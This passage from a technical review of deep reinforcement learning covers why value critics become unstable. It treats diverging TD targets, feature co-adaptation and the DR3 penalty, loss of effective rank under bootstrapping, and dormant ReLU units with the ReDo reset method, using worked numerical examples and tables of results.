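The condition for a single transition suggests one reason. If both feature vectors have length 1, φ·φ is 1 and φ·φ′ can't exceed 1, so γ φ·φ′ is always smaller than φ·φ. An update to the final layer can then no longer raise the target faster than the estimate for that transition. This guarantee doesn't extend to earlier layers or to combinations of several transitions.

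Hussing and colleagues also found divergence in ordinary training. On a humanoid running task with an update-to-data ratio of 32, the values diverged at different times in different runs, not only near the start. Scaling features to length 1 clearly improved SAC at ratios of 8 and 32 across a set of DeepMind Control tasks, with ten runs per task. At a ratio of 8, the normalised agent did about as well as an unnormalised agent that used a ratio of 32 and periodically reset its networks.

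The result was even clearer on the simulated dog tasks, where SAC with resets did no better than random actions, but SAC with normalised features performed very well with just one update per step. If a method removes divergence and learning recovers, that is stronger evidence that divergence harms learning than a correlation between large values and low scores.

The normalised agent still did slightly worse at a ratio of 32 than at 8, although its values no longer ran away, so divergence was not the only problem. Resetting only the actor recovered a meaningful part of the lost performance. On one hopping task, replacing the usual pair of critics with a single critic helped the agent escape a poor solution, probably because using the lower of two estimates had been too pessimistic. On some other tasks, though, learning with a single critic was unstable.

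### Does training make consecutive states more similar?

The features in the two-state example are fixed, but a neural network learns its own. If TD learning itself increases φ·φ′, a critic that starts out stable might become unstable with more training. Several researchers who had worked on implicit under-parameterisation tested this idea in offline learning, where the dataset is fixed, so changes in the data could not explain the result.

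Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *DR3*, used 1 per cent of the transitions that a DQN agent had collected on two Atari games. They trained critics in four ways, which differed in the target:

| Method | Target for the current pair | Feature dot products |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo regression | The recorded return | Low and stable |
| Offline SARSA | Reward plus the value of the next action in the data | Low and stable |
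| TD-learning | Reward plus the average value of actions that the original policy might have taken | Kept rising |
| Q-learning | Reward plus the value of the highest-rated next action | Kept rising |

Offline SARSA also bootstraps, so bootstrapping alone did not cause the rise. It estimates the same Q-function as the TD-learning method, since both evaluate the policy that produced the data. But only the TD-learning method can use actions in its targets that do not appear in the dataset.

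Such an action need not be unusual. If the original policy moved left 70 per cent of the time and right 30 per cent, the dataset may contain only the left move for a given state. The TD-learning target includes both moves, so the critic must estimate the value of moving right in that state, even though no transition provides a target for it. In the two-state example, this corresponds to bootstrapping from the second state without updating it.

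The growth of the dot product φ·φ′ is called feature co-adaptation. It began while the average value estimates were still stable, so it was not just a side effect of exploding values. TD-learning with large dot products later became unstable and produced incorrect values. Kumar and colleagues saw the same difference between TD-learning and offline SARSA in two grid mazes, where they trained on only 256 transitions. The dot products rose under both methods at first, but under offline SARSA they then levelled off or fell.

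To test whether a good critic would stay good with further training, they restarted DQN and CQL from a high-scoring network with small dot products. Performance fell immediately and the dot products rose, although the training losses were generally small, meaning that the critic was fitting its targets. On *Asterix*, CQL's score fell from about 5,000 to 2,000. Neither high training loss nor a poor starting point can therefore explain the decline.

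### The derived implicit regulariser

Kumar and colleagues attribute co-adaptation to implicit regularisation. When many sets of weights fit the targets equally well, noise from random batches makes the weights drift among them. In supervised learning, the drift tends to favour solutions with small gradients, which often generalise well.

For TD learning, they derived a different preference. Let g be the gradient of Q(s, a) with respect to the weights and g′ the gradient of Q(s′, a′). In the simplest version, the weights settle only where the drift no longer lowers

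R = Σ ( g·g − γ g·g′ )

The sum runs over the transitions in the dataset. The first term, g·g, is the squared length of the gradient. It also appears in supervised learning and favours estimates that change little when the weights change slightly. The second term comes from bootstrapping and has a minus sign, so a larger dot product between consecutive gradients lowers R. For the final layer, the gradient is the feature vector, so this term becomes −γ φ·φ′. The algorithm treats g′ as a constant when it computes the drift, as it does the target in the TD update.

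Suppose g has length 1 and g′ points in the same direction with length 3. With γ = 0.99, their contribution to R is 1 − 2.97 = −1.97. If g′ also has length 1, the contribution is 0.01. Minimising R therefore favours the long next-state gradients that can make a transition diverge.

This can't go on indefinitely if every next pair also appears as a current pair in the dataset, as in offline SARSA, because the long gradient then also adds a large g·g term. When the next pairs are the current pairs in a different order, R can't fall below (1 − γ) times the sum of the squared gradient lengths, so the network lowers R by shrinking the gradients, as in supervised learning. A next pair that never appears as a current pair has no g·g term to balance its contribution, which fits the difference between the four training methods.

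The proof requires the weights to be already near a point where every TD error in the dataset is zero, the learning rate to be small, and the main directions of the noise to match those of the TD update. The simple formula for R also requires the accumulated noise to be equally strong in every direction. Nobody knows the true form of the noise in advance, even in supervised learning.

Yue and colleagues object to the first assumption because critics rarely reach near-zero loss in practice. The losses in the restarted runs were small, which partly addresses this objection, but a small loss does not mean that every TD error was close to zero. The theory is best read as a reason to expect co-adaptation under unseen actions, not as proof that it must occur in every deep agent.

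Kumar and colleagues also show how this similarity could do harm. If a critic keeps its features fixed and learns only the final layer, TD learning fails to converge when the sum of φ·φ′ over the dataset is at least 1/γ times the sum of φ·φ. This extends the condition for one transition to a whole dataset. A critic can also diverge without meeting this condition.

Dot products can rise without the critic approaching this limit. If every feature becomes ten times as large and the final weights become ten times as small, the values stay the same, but φ·φ′ and φ·φ both increase 100-fold. The ratio that determines convergence therefore doesn't change, although the larger features make each update to the final layer larger. Kumar and colleagues mainly plotted φ·φ′, which can rise because the features grow or because the ratio increases.

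The cosine similarity of consecutive features (their dot product after scaling both to length 1) was not a reliable warning sign either. It was already close to 1 on the Atari games, and on the MuJoCo hopper it fell while the dot product rose. Feature length must therefore account for part of the problem.

### Penalising similar features

If large dot products cause the decline, reducing them should help. Kumar and colleagues added a penalty to the loss:

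new loss = usual loss + c · Σ φ(s, a) · φ(s′, a′)

The coefficient c sets the strength of the penalty, DR3, which counters the bootstrapping term in R. DR3 uses only the final layer because computing gradients for the whole network would be slow. A more computationally demanding version, based on a different model of the noise, gave similar results on four of five games.

They tested DR3 on 17 Atari games with CQL and with REM, which trains an ensemble of Q-functions on random mixtures of their estimates. To measure stability, they averaged the normalised scores over the whole of training, so an agent that peaked early and then declined would score poorly:

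| Dataset | CQL | CQL with DR3 | REM | REM with DR3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random 1% of DQN's data | 43.7 | 56.9 | 4.0 | 16.5 |
| Random 5% | 78.1 | 105.7 | 25.9 | 60.2 |
| First 10% | 59.3 | 65.8 | 53.3 | 73.8 |

The average improvement over the three datasets is about 25 per cent for CQL and 160 per cent for REM. The REM average is high largely because the score on the smallest dataset quadrupled from a very low base. On the first 10 per cent of the data, REM improved by 38 per cent.

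On the harder D4RL tasks, DR3 improved CQL by about 60 per cent. In two large ant mazes, CQL scored 3.3 and 1.3 after 2 million updates, compared with 28.0 and 25.7 when DR3 was added. These tests used only three runs per task. They also deliberately trained for longer than usual with a higher learning rate, so they measure resistance to late decline more than performance under normal settings. In the restarted *Asterix* run, CQL with DR3 fell only from 5,000 to about 4,300.

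The penalty often also kept the effective rank from falling. With REM, however, it raised scores while lowering the rank, so better performance did not require a higher rank.

These gains make it likely that large dot products, or something that changes with them, contribute to offline failures, but they do not show that similarity in direction is the cause. When consecutive features already point in nearly the same direction, the easiest way to reduce their dot product is to shorten them. DR3 may therefore work partly by limiting feature length, which Hussing and colleagues do more directly by fixing it at 1.

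When Yue and colleagues added DR3 to Diffusion-QL, an offline agent with a more flexible policy, it made no substantial difference to stability or performance, even after a thorough search for a good coefficient. Slower target networks do not reliably reduce co-adaptation. In a grid maze, Kumar and colleagues found that the dot products fell when the target network updated every 10 steps instead of every 5, but rose rapidly when the delay between updates was much longer.

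The DR3 experiments also did not vary the size of the critic, so they do not test whether co-adaptation gets worse with size. It plausibly does, because the theory requires a network that can drift among many solutions, and a larger network usually has more of them.

### Three interacting sources of instability

In *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) treat runaway values as part of a wider problem. They describe faults in the targets, the choice of actions and the weights, and argue that each can make the others worse.

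The proposed feedback loop in the targets starts with a positive reward after action a. The update raises the value of a in the current state. Since the next state looks similar and the network has a separate output for each action, the value of a rises there too. This makes a more likely to be the highest-valued action used in the next target, which raises its value further. In the game *Alien*, the highest-valued next action matched the previous action unusually often. This fits the proposed loop, but it could also reflect good play, since repeating a move is often sensible in an Atari game.

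Unlike the two-state example, this loop has a limit. If the next-state value rises as fast as the current one, repeated updates lead to Q = r + γQ, and the value settles at r / (1 − γ). With a reward of 1 and γ = 0.99, the limit is 100. The loop can therefore make an action look far too valuable, but for estimates to reach a million, the next value must rise faster than the current one.

Random errors in the estimates can also change which action looks best. If two actions are truly worth 10 and 9.9, an error of 0.2 in one estimate can reverse their order. The agent then collects worse data even if its errors average to zero. Finally, a few weights in a layer can become much larger than the rest when the agent reuses its data heavily. Chen and colleagues measure this by dividing the largest absolute weight by the 99th percentile. They found that this ratio increased with the update-to-data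 ratio, especially in the layers after the image encoder, and they link it to a loss of plasticity.

Their agent addresses all of these faults. After a positive reward, it cannot use the same action in the next target. It also limits the targets, averages an ensemble of critics and resets layers whose weights become too uneven. On Atari 100k, it reached an interquartile mean of 1.070 times the human level, compared with 1.045 for BBF, a strong earlier agent. BBF had a higher plain mean, at 2.247 compared with 1.799. On Procgen, a set of games with randomly generated levels, the new agent scored 0.39 on unseen levels, compared with 0.27 for PPO.

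We can't tell from these scores which fault mattered most, because the agent combined many changes. Chen and colleagues tested some of them separately on four Atari games. Allowing repeated actions in the targets clearly hurt performance only on *Alien*, and in some of the other games it made no difference or helped slightly. Resetting uneven layers also gave a clear gain only on *Alien*. Enlarging the ensemble from 2 critics to 16 helped in most of the games, which suggests that random errors in the estimates were a more widespread problem across these games than the reward loop.

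## Implicit under-parameterisation: how features lose rank

A critic can fail even when its values stay within a plausible range. If its features become too similar across states, the final layer can no longer give those states the different values they should have. Kumar and colleagues called this problem implicit under-parameterisation in 2020. A critic with 512 features can end up with about as little capacity as one with 20 if training leaves only 20 directions in use, and adding more units may then help little.

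### Counting the directions in use

The effective rank comes from the singular values of the feature matrix Φ, listed from the largest, σ₁, to the smallest, σ_d:

srank(Φ) = the smallest k for which (σ₁ + … + σ_k) / (σ₁ + … + σ_d) ≥ 1 − δ

Kumar and colleagues set δ to 0.01, so the k strongest directions must account for 99 per cent of the sum.

Suppose a critic has four features, with singular values of 100, 10, 1 and 0.5. They add up to 111.5, so the 99 per cent threshold is about 110.4. The first two values add up to 110, just below the threshold, and the first three add up to 111, so the effective rank is 3. If the first singular value grows to 1,000 and the others stay the same, the threshold becomes about 1,001.4. The first two values now add up to 1,010, so the effective rank is 2. If the first value grows to 1,200, the effective rank is 1.

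No direction has shrunk in this example. The critic can still represent every function it could before, because the final layer can give a weak direction a large weight, but learning that weight may take a long time. When gradient descent fits the final layer to fixed targets, the error along a direction shrinks at a rate proportional to the square of its singular value. The error therefore shrinks a million times more slowly along a direction with a singular value of 1 than along one with a value of 1,000.

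Unlike the dot products in the previous section, the effective rank does not change when all the features grow by the same factor. Some papers use "effective rank" for a different quantity, so ranks from papers with different definitions are not comparable. *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not* (Bu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses a measure based on the entropy of the singular values. This measure falls from about 1.5 to 1.1 when the first singular value in the example grows from 100 to 1,000.

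### Rank loss on Atari and MuJoCo

Kumar and colleagues trained DQN offline on five Atari games, using a random 5 per cent of the transitions that an earlier DQN agent had collected, or 2.5 million per game. They ran each game five times and measured the effective rank on samples of 2,048 transitions. The rank fell after an early period of learning, often until only 20 to 100 of the 512 directions remained active. Scores generally fell as well, and the drop in rank tended to begin near the peak score.

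At the standard settings, a full run makes about 31 million updates, so each transition appears in about 400 batches. The rank also collapsed with a dataset four times as large, which covered the games much more broadly. This is evidence against a lack of data as the cause, but the test only reduced reuse, since each transition still appeared in about 100 batches or more. CQL lost rank in a similar way despite its safeguard against overestimation, so overestimation is unlikely to be the only cause.

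In online learning, higher update-to-data ratios made the rank fall earlier and further, and scores were worse. An agent that makes eight updates per step instead of one also makes eight times as many in total, which could explain the difference. Kumar and colleagues therefore compared the runs after equal numbers of updates. Higher ratios still went with lower ranks in four of the five games. Rainbow showed the same pattern on 16 games, although it uses multi-step targets, prioritised replay and predicted distributions of returns.

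With SAC on MuJoCo, more frequent bootstrapped updates did not always reduce the effective rank. On three of the easier tasks (HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d), higher ratios increased it, and the agents performed well. On the more complex Ant task, both rank and performance fell.

Rank can also recover. *Stackelberg Coupling of Online Representation Learning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used the 99 per cent measure to compare a baseline agent with a new one, SCORER, on a simplified version of the Atari game *Breakout*. SCORER's rank was close to the maximum from early in training, and the baseline's reached a similar level after about 40 million steps. SCORER's lead in score was largest while the ranks differed most, but this timing can't show which difference caused the other.

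### Is bootstrapping the cause?

Kumar and colleagues also used a grid maze of 256 cells, small enough to compute the true Q-function exactly. They trained a critic with two hidden layers of 64 units by fitted Q-iteration. The rank fell more with 200 gradient steps per round of frozen targets than with 10. When the same kind of network learned the true Q-function by ordinary regression, its rank stayed much higher, so the true Q-function alone does not explain the low rank.

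They then changed one part of the training at a time:

| Training procedure | Test bed | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, with new random weights in every round | Grid maze | Fell |
| Bootstrapped evaluation of a fixed policy | Atari | Fell |
| Regression on Monte Carlo returns | Atari | Rose, then levelled off |
| Regression on the exact values of a changing policy | Grid maze | Did not fall significantly |

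Only the targets carried over between rounds when the critics were re-initialised, so damage that builds up in the weights can't explain the critics' loss of rank. Rank also collapsed under a fixed policy, so the collapse requires neither the maximum over actions nor a changing policy.

Monte Carlo returns are also noisier than bootstrapped targets, and a network may use extra directions to fit the noise. But the exact values in the maze had no noise, and they also prevented the collapse. Together, these tests are good evidence that bootstrapping was necessary for the rank loss in these settings, though the three easier MuJoCo tasks show that it is not sufficient.

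### Does a low rank hurt the critic?

A fall in rank matters only if the critic loses directions it needs. Kumar and colleagues tested this in the maze by taking the features at different points in training and fitting a new linear layer to the true Q-function. The fitting error rose as the rank fell, and by the end of training the features could not predict the true values at all. In a version of the maze where every cell had its own input, the rank fell by only about five, the fitting error decreased and the agent learned a good policy.

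The true Q-function is unknown on Atari, so the experiments there measured TD error instead. In *Seaquest*, TD error rose as the rank fell, and the score levelled off. This would be consistent with a critic that can no longer fit its targets. But the restarted runs in the DR3 experiments declined despite small training losses, so an inability to fit the targets can't explain every decline.

A low rank can be harmless. *Towards a Better Understanding of Representation Dynamics under TD-learning* (Tang and Munos, 2023) gives an extreme example, in which a critic whose only feature is the true value function has a rank of 1 and makes no error. But that feature is useful for only one policy and one set of rewards, and a single direction may not be enough to fit the intermediate targets during training.

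Later results weakened the evidence for a link between rank and performance. Bu and colleagues trained SAC with critics 2,048 units wide and 16 updates per step. On HalfCheetah, the critics' rank collapsed, but the agent's returns continued to rise. Gulcehre and colleagues had found in 2022 that rank tracks performance poorly in offline learning.

### A kernel model of repeated fitting

Kumar and colleagues proposed two simplified models of how bootstrapping could reduce rank. In one, the critic is a kernel machine, which predicts the value of a state-action pair from its similarity to the pairs in the data. In each round, it minimises the squared error on the current targets plus a penalty on complicated functions. The penalty, with strength c, represents the effect of stopping gradient descent early.

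This procedure shrinks patterns in the targets by different amounts. If the kernel represents a pattern with strength g, the fitted function keeps a fraction g / (g + c) of it. With c = 1, a pattern of strength 19 keeps 95 per cent of its size, while a pattern of strength 1 keeps 50 per cent.

The model builds on *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space* (Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett, 2020). In self-distillation, a network trains repeatedly on its own predictions, with no new information about the task. If the two fractions stayed the same, five rounds would leave about 77 per cent of the stronger pattern and 3 per cent of the weaker one. Mobahi and colleagues found that a few rounds can reduce overfitting, but further rounds can leave the network too simple to fit the data.

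In value learning, the rewards enter again in every round. Let A be the matrix that applies the shrinkage, P the matrix of probabilities of moving from one state-action pair to the next under a fixed policy, and R the rewards. If the estimates start at zero, then after k rounds they are

Q_k = A · (I + S + S² + … + S^(k−1)) · R, where S = γPA

Suppose that S has two perpendicular directions, with eigenvalues of 0.9 and 0.5. Each direction of the sum in brackets is then an ordinary geometric series, equal to (1 − λ^k) / (1 − λ) for eigenvalue λ:

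| Rounds | Direction with 0.9 | Direction with 0.5 | Smaller divided by larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.90 | 1.50 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 2.71 | 1.75 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 4.10 | 1.94 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 6.51 | 2.00 | 0.31 |
| Limit | 10.00 | 2.00 | 0.20 |

Both directions grow, but the one with the larger eigenvalue grows for longer. Kumar and colleagues proved that this happens for any pair of unequal singular values if S is a normal matrix, whose singular values equal the absolute values of its eigenvalues. When all the eigenvalues are real and non-negative, as here, the ratio falls in every round and the effective rank of the sum never rises. Otherwise the ratio can rise temporarily, but it still falls along an infinite sequence of rounds.

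PA is not always normal. Kumar and colleagues obtained a similar result for almost all matrices by defining the rank with eigenvalues instead of singular values. For real features, the two versions of the rank followed almost the same trend.

The theorem explains less rank loss than the experiments show. In the table, the effective rank stays at 2 because the smaller direction still makes up a sixth of the total at the limit. If the eigenvalues of S lie between 0 and 0.99, the singular values of the sum end up between 1 and 100, so the sum's effective rank can't fall below about half the number of directions. A collapse to 20 out of 512 would need another cause, such as the shrinkage from A outside the brackets.

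The ratio also falls when learning succeeds. For a table of values, A leaves the targets unchanged and S is γP. The sum then has the same growing imbalance, but the estimates converge to the true values. Errors come from the shrinkage, which bootstrapping compounds. Suppose the true value is ten times the immediate reward for both patterns. Ordinary regression on the true values would keep 95 per cent of one pattern and 50 per cent of the other. With bootstrapping, the estimates settle at about 66 per cent and 9 per cent of the true values.

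Finally, a kernel machine has fixed features, so the theorem describes the map from rewards to values, whereas the experiments measured the rank of features that change during training. Kumar and colleagues treat the two as counterparts, but the theorem does not prove that a network's features must collapse.

### Deep linear networks

The other model, a deep linear network, does learn its features. It multiplies its input by several weight matrices with no activation function between them. It can represent only linear functions, but gradient descent changes its weights non-linearly because each layer's gradient depends on the other layers' weights.

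For a network with N layers, including the final one, a singular value σ of the feature part changes at a speed proportional to

σ^(2 − 2/(N − 1)) × (how strongly the loss gradient acts on that direction)

With five layers, the exponent is 1.5. Suppose two singular values start at 4 and 1 and the gradient pushes equally hard on both. When the larger one reaches 16, the smaller one has reached only about 1.8, so their ratio has risen from 4 to 9. With three layers, the fewest the analysis covers, the exponent is 1. Equal pushes then leave the ratio unchanged, and it grows only if the gradient pushes harder on the larger value.

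The growing imbalance explains how rank can fall within one round of fitting. To study many rounds, Kumar and colleagues made a further simplification. They assumed that each round ends at the weights that minimise

(error in fitting the targets) + λ · (effective rank of the features)

Here λ > 0 sets the strength of the preference for low rank. Suppose the new targets equal the old estimates. The network could keep its old weights, which fit the targets perfectly and leave the rank unchanged. It will move to different weights only if they lower the rank enough to outweigh the fitting error they introduce. The next round starts from those weights, so the reductions in rank accumulate.

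Rewards and transitions can also make the targets more complex than the previous estimates. If they can add at most c_j to the rank in round j, then after k rounds

rank ≤ initial rank + (sum of all c_j) − (sum of all fitting errors, each divided by its λ)

Suppose the initial rank is 100, each round can add 2, and each fitting error divided by λ is 5. After ten rounds the rank is at most 100 + 10 × (2 − 5) = 70. If each round could add 8, the upper bound would be 130, which would not imply any loss.

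Near the correct Q-function, the new targets are almost the same as the old estimates. Kumar and colleagues proved that c_j is then zero, so the rank falls in that round if the critic does not fit its targets perfectly. This fits the Atari runs, where the collapse tended to begin near the peak score, although a high score does not prove that the values were nearly correct. The result covers only one round at a time, because an update can move the critic away from the correct solution.

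The proofs assume a fixed policy, a fixed dataset and very small gradient steps. They also require all layers except the last to start with matching singular values, and the network to be able to represent every target exactly. The most important assumption is the explicit preference for low rank. Kumar and colleagues motivate it with the uneven growth of singular values but acknowledge that its true form is unknown. The model shows how bootstrapping would compound such a preference, but the experiments have to establish whether this happens in real critics.

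The exponent in the speed formula rises towards 2 as layers are added, so deeper critics should develop more uneven features. Width does not appear in the formula. This would fit the earlier evidence on depth and width, but the Atari experiments used only critics of the standard size, so they did not test whether larger critics lose more rank.

### A penalty on uneven singular values

If low rank harms performance, raising it should help. The effective rank is a whole number, which gradient descent can't optimise directly, so Kumar and colleagues penalised a simpler quantity:

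new loss = TD loss + 0.001 · (σ²max − σ²min)

The penalty pushes the largest singular value down and the smallest one up. With the penalty, the rank in the maze declined gradually and levelled off instead of collapsing. The penalty raised the rank on most Atari games. One exception was *Pong* with the larger dataset, where performance was also poor.

Across 16 Atari games, the effect on scores depended on the agent:

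| Agent | Setting | Median change in score |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | Offline | +74.5% |
| CQL | Offline | +14.1% |
| Rainbow | Online, 4 updates per step | +20.6% |
| DQN | Online | −11.5% |

With the penalty, offline DQN improved on all 16 games, CQL on 11 and Rainbow on 12. Offline DQN's gain is large partly because plain DQN performs poorly on small fixed datasets. Kumar and colleagues chose the penalty's strength using five of the same 16 games.

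These gains are hard to attribute to rank alone. With singular values of 100, 10, 1 and 0.5, the penalty is 10,000 − 0.25, so nearly all of it comes from the largest value. A critic can therefore reduce the penalty by shortening its features and enlarging its final weights to match, without changing its estimates or effective rank. Hussing and colleagues found that limiting feature length can stabilise training by itself. A fair test would raise the rank while keeping feature length constant.

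The loss for online DQN is also hard to explain if low rank is the main problem. Kumar and colleagues concluded that the penalty treats a symptom rather than the root cause. They suggested that extra training tasks might produce useful features more reliably than directly penalising the features' singular values.

### When TD learning preserves or builds features

Other simplified models lead to different conclusions about rank. *On The Effect of Auxiliary Tasks on Representation Dynamics* (2021) studies a linear model in which TD learning trains the features and the final weights together, possibly at different rates. Tang and Munos note that its analysis effectively holds the final weights fixed, in which case all the features can converge to the same direction.

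Tang and Munos considered the opposite extreme, in which the final layer reaches its best TD solution before every small change to the features. At that solution, the remaining TD errors, averaged over next states, are perpendicular to every feature. The features change only in the direction of these errors, so their lengths and the angles between them stay constant. This keeps all the singular values constant, so the effective rank can't fall even though the critic bootstraps.

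This suggests that rank loss depends on how well the final layer adapts as the features change. But when Tang and Munos raised the final layer's learning rate in DQN, performance usually got worse, probably because that layer corrected most of the error itself and left less for the features to learn from.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Feature Evolution of Temporal Difference Learning*, went further and proved that TD updates can build useful features. Their critics are two-layer ReLU networks, which have an activation function, unlike the linear models. The proof applies to a family of problems they constructed for it. At each of H stages, the agent observes d numbers and chooses an action. The rewards and transitions depend on a quadratic pattern in the observation, such as the square of its component along an unknown direction. The critic receives only the raw numbers and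 has to learn the pattern.

Li and colleagues compared updating the whole critic with updating only its final layer. The full update's response to the quadratic pattern was 2(d + 1) times as large as the final-layer update's, or 22 times for d = 10. The full update also gave lower prediction error when there were enough data and units. Changing the hidden layer therefore helped, even though the critic's targets could come from an imperfect estimate.

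They also showed that such estimates can be used to train earlier stages. In one version of the problem, the agent has two actions and receives a reward only at the end. Suppose the critic's estimates for the two actions at the last stage are c + βg and c − βg, where g is the pattern. The larger estimate is c + β|g|. This value is correlated with the pattern, and the previous action affects which observations come next, so the previous stage gets a useful signal even though its own reward is zero. The coefficient β only has to be positive, not accurate. As all the stages continue to learn, one part of the error shrinks exponentially with the number of updates divided by Hd. The rest comes from limited data and width.

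These results do not contradict the collapse that Kumar and colleagues observed, because the training procedures differ in ways that affect rank. Li and colleagues use a separate critic for each stage. The last critic learns from rewards alone, and each earlier critic learns from the one after it. No critic bootstraps from itself, so their method avoids the loop in which a network repeatedly fits its own simplified predictions.

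Every update also uses newly collected episodes. The number of updates needed is roughly proportional to Hd, which is a few hundred when H and d are both around 15. A full offline Atari run uses tens of millions. Kumar and colleagues saw the rank fall after an initial period of learning, and the new theory is closer to that period. It also requires very wide networks whose individual weights stay close to their random starting values, which makes a collapse in rank unlikely.

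The two studies also measured different things. Li and colleagues proved that the features become better aligned with the targets and that predictions improve, but they did not analyse the effective rank, which can fall at the same time. In the four-feature example, if the critic needs the direction that grows from 100 to 1,000, its predictions can improve while its effective rank falls from 3 to 2.

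## Dormant neurons: units that stop responding

A network can also lose capacity one unit at a time. Most of the critics described so far use the ReLU activation. If a ReLU unit's input is negative for every state in the data, the unit outputs zero for all of those states and no gradient reaches its incoming weights. It can then recover only if the layers before it change. In the last hidden layer, each such unit adds a column of zeros to the feature matrix and lowers the highest possible rank by one.

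In *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) found that the share of inactive, or dormant, units in DQN rises steadily during training. They proposed a method called ReDo that gives these units new weights. If dormancy explained the instability of large critics, it would become more common or more harmful as networks grow.

### The dormancy score

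The score compares a unit's average output with the average for its layer:

score of a unit = (mean absolute activation of the unit) / (mean absolute activation over all units in the layer)

A unit is dormant at threshold τ if its score is τ or less. Suppose a layer has four units, A to D, whose activations average 1.0 across the layer. The last column shows the scores if A's activation rises to 200 and the others stay the same:

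| Unit | Mean activation | Score | Score when A rises to 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 2.0 | 3.96 |
| B | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.030 |
| C | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.0095 |
| D | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.0004 |

At first, no unit is dormant at a threshold of 0, and only D is dormant at 0.025 or 0.1. A's activation then rises, which increases the layer average to 50.5. C and D are now dormant at 0.025, and B, C and D are dormant at 0.1, although the outputs of these three units have not changed.

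Sokar and colleagues write that the scores in a layer sum to 1, but their formula makes them average 1. The scores also stay the same if every activation in the layer shrinks by the same factor, so they can't show that a whole layer has become weak.

A threshold of 0 avoids both problems, because a unit that always outputs zero scores zero whatever the other units do. Sokar and colleagues used this threshold to show that the number of dormant units rises, so a few very active units can't explain that rise. They used thresholds above zero mainly for the repair. Other papers define dormancy differently, so their percentages are not always comparable. *Simplicial Embeddings Improve Sample Efficiency in Actor-Critic Agents* (2025) counts units whose activation is below an absolute cut-off such as 0.00001, which would find no dormant units in either version of the example.

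### Why units become dormant

Sokar and colleagues suspected that changing targets made units dormant. They first tested this outside reinforcement learning, by training a small convolutional network to classify 10,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of labelled pictures. With fixed labels, the share of dormant units fell over 100 passes through the data. When they reshuffled the labels every 20 passes, the share rose, jumping sharply at each reshuffle.

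An online agent's data change too, so they also measured dormancy in offline training on a fixed Atari dataset. Dormancy still grew, so it does not require changing data. When they replaced the bootstrapped targets with fixed random ones, dormancy fell, which points to the changing targets as a cause. However, random targets also have no pattern to learn, and memorising them may keep more units in use. The Monte Carlo returns that Kumar and colleagues used in their study of rank would have been a closer control.

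Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks*, traced how units die after a sudden change. They trained a small network to memorise random labels for images of handwritten digits, then reshuffled the labels. The network was now confidently wrong, so the first updates reduced its confidence, mainly by shrinking the features. Shrinking a ReLU unit's output requires lowering its input, and for many units the updates lowered the input for every image. The steps were also large, because Adam was still scaling them by an average of the much smaller gradients from before the change. Within a few updates, some units had negative inputs for all the images.

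With Adam's usual settings, a steady gradient produces steps about the size of the learning rate. If the gradient suddenly becomes 1,000 times larger and stays there, the steps peak at about 6.5 times the learning rate after a dozen updates. Resetting Adam's averages before the change roughly halved the number of dead units. But outdated averages can't be the only cause, because the CIFAR-10 network also developed dormant units when trained using gradient descent with momentum instead of Adam.

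The size of each change also matters. When Lyle and colleagues replaced only 1 per cent of the labels at a time, later learning hardly suffered, but it declined much faster when they replaced 10 per cent at a time. Bootstrapped targets could resemble either case, because they drift slowly when the target network follows the critic gradually but jump when DQN overwrites its target network.

Dormancy also rose with the update-to-data ratio when Sokar and colleagues trained DQN at ratios of 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 2, and scores fell at the higher ratios. Cutting the learning rate by a factor of four at a ratio of 1 reduced dormancy and improved scores, but many units still became dormant.

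They also tried leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by 0.01 instead of replacing them with zero. Dormancy fell only slightly. The number of dead units may have fallen further, because a leaky unit can count as dormant even though some gradient still reaches its weights. For example, a unit whose input is always −1 outputs −0.01, so its score can be below 0.1, the threshold for these tests.

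### What dormant units cost the agent

Units that became dormant seemed to stay dormant. Sokar and colleagues compared the currently dormant units in the last hidden layer with those that had been dormant earlier. They measured the overlap as the number of units in both sets divided by the size of the smaller set, and it rose during training. But this overlap can be high even if many units recover. If 100 units were dormant earlier, 40 are dormant now and 38 are in both sets, the overlap is 38/40, or 0.95, although 62 of the original 100 units have recovered.

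Sokar and colleagues got better evidence by permanently removing every unit they found dormant during training, which did not hurt DQN's performance. They got the same result with SAC on MuJoCo, where dormancy grew in both the actor and the critic.

Removing a unit that always outputs zero can't change the critic's current estimates. But the agents also continued to learn as well after the removal as before, so the dormant units would not have contributed later if they had stayed. Dormant units therefore do harm only by taking the place of working units that could have learned something. If 100 of a critic's 512 features are dormant, it should perform like a critic with 412 features, which is a problem only if 412 are too few or have become hard to train.

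Sokar and colleagues also tested directly whether a network with many dormant units can still learn. They took a DQN network that had trained on *Demon Attack* for 40 million frames at a ratio of 1 and trained it by ordinary regression to copy the outputs of a better DQN agent. They gave a newly initialised network the same task. The new network improved steadily, while the old one got worse and its share of dormant units kept rising.

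The old network had clearly lost plasticity, but it also differed from the new one in the size of its weights, the rank of its features and everything else that training changes, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of dormancy. A more direct test would have replaced only the dormant units before the regression began.

### Recycling dormant neurons

ReDo replaces dormant units throughout training. The procedure has four steps:

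1. Train the agent as usual for 1,000 steps.
2. Run a batch of 64 states through the network and compute every unit's score.
3. For each unit at or below the threshold, draw new incoming weights from the distribution used at the start of training.
4. Set that unit's outgoing weights to zero, and resume training.

Setting the outgoing weights to zero in step 4 prevents the reset unit from disturbing the critic's estimates. Suppose a dormant unit has an average activation of 0.02 and an outgoing weight of 3, so it contributes 0.06 on average to the next layer. After the reset, its activation may be 1.2, but its contribution is 1.2 × 0 = 0. The next update can still change the outgoing weight, because that weight's gradient depends on the unit's activation, which is not zero. Once the outgoing weight is no longer zero, gradients also reach the incoming weights. When Sokar and colleagues gave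 the outgoing weights random values instead, the agents scored lower.

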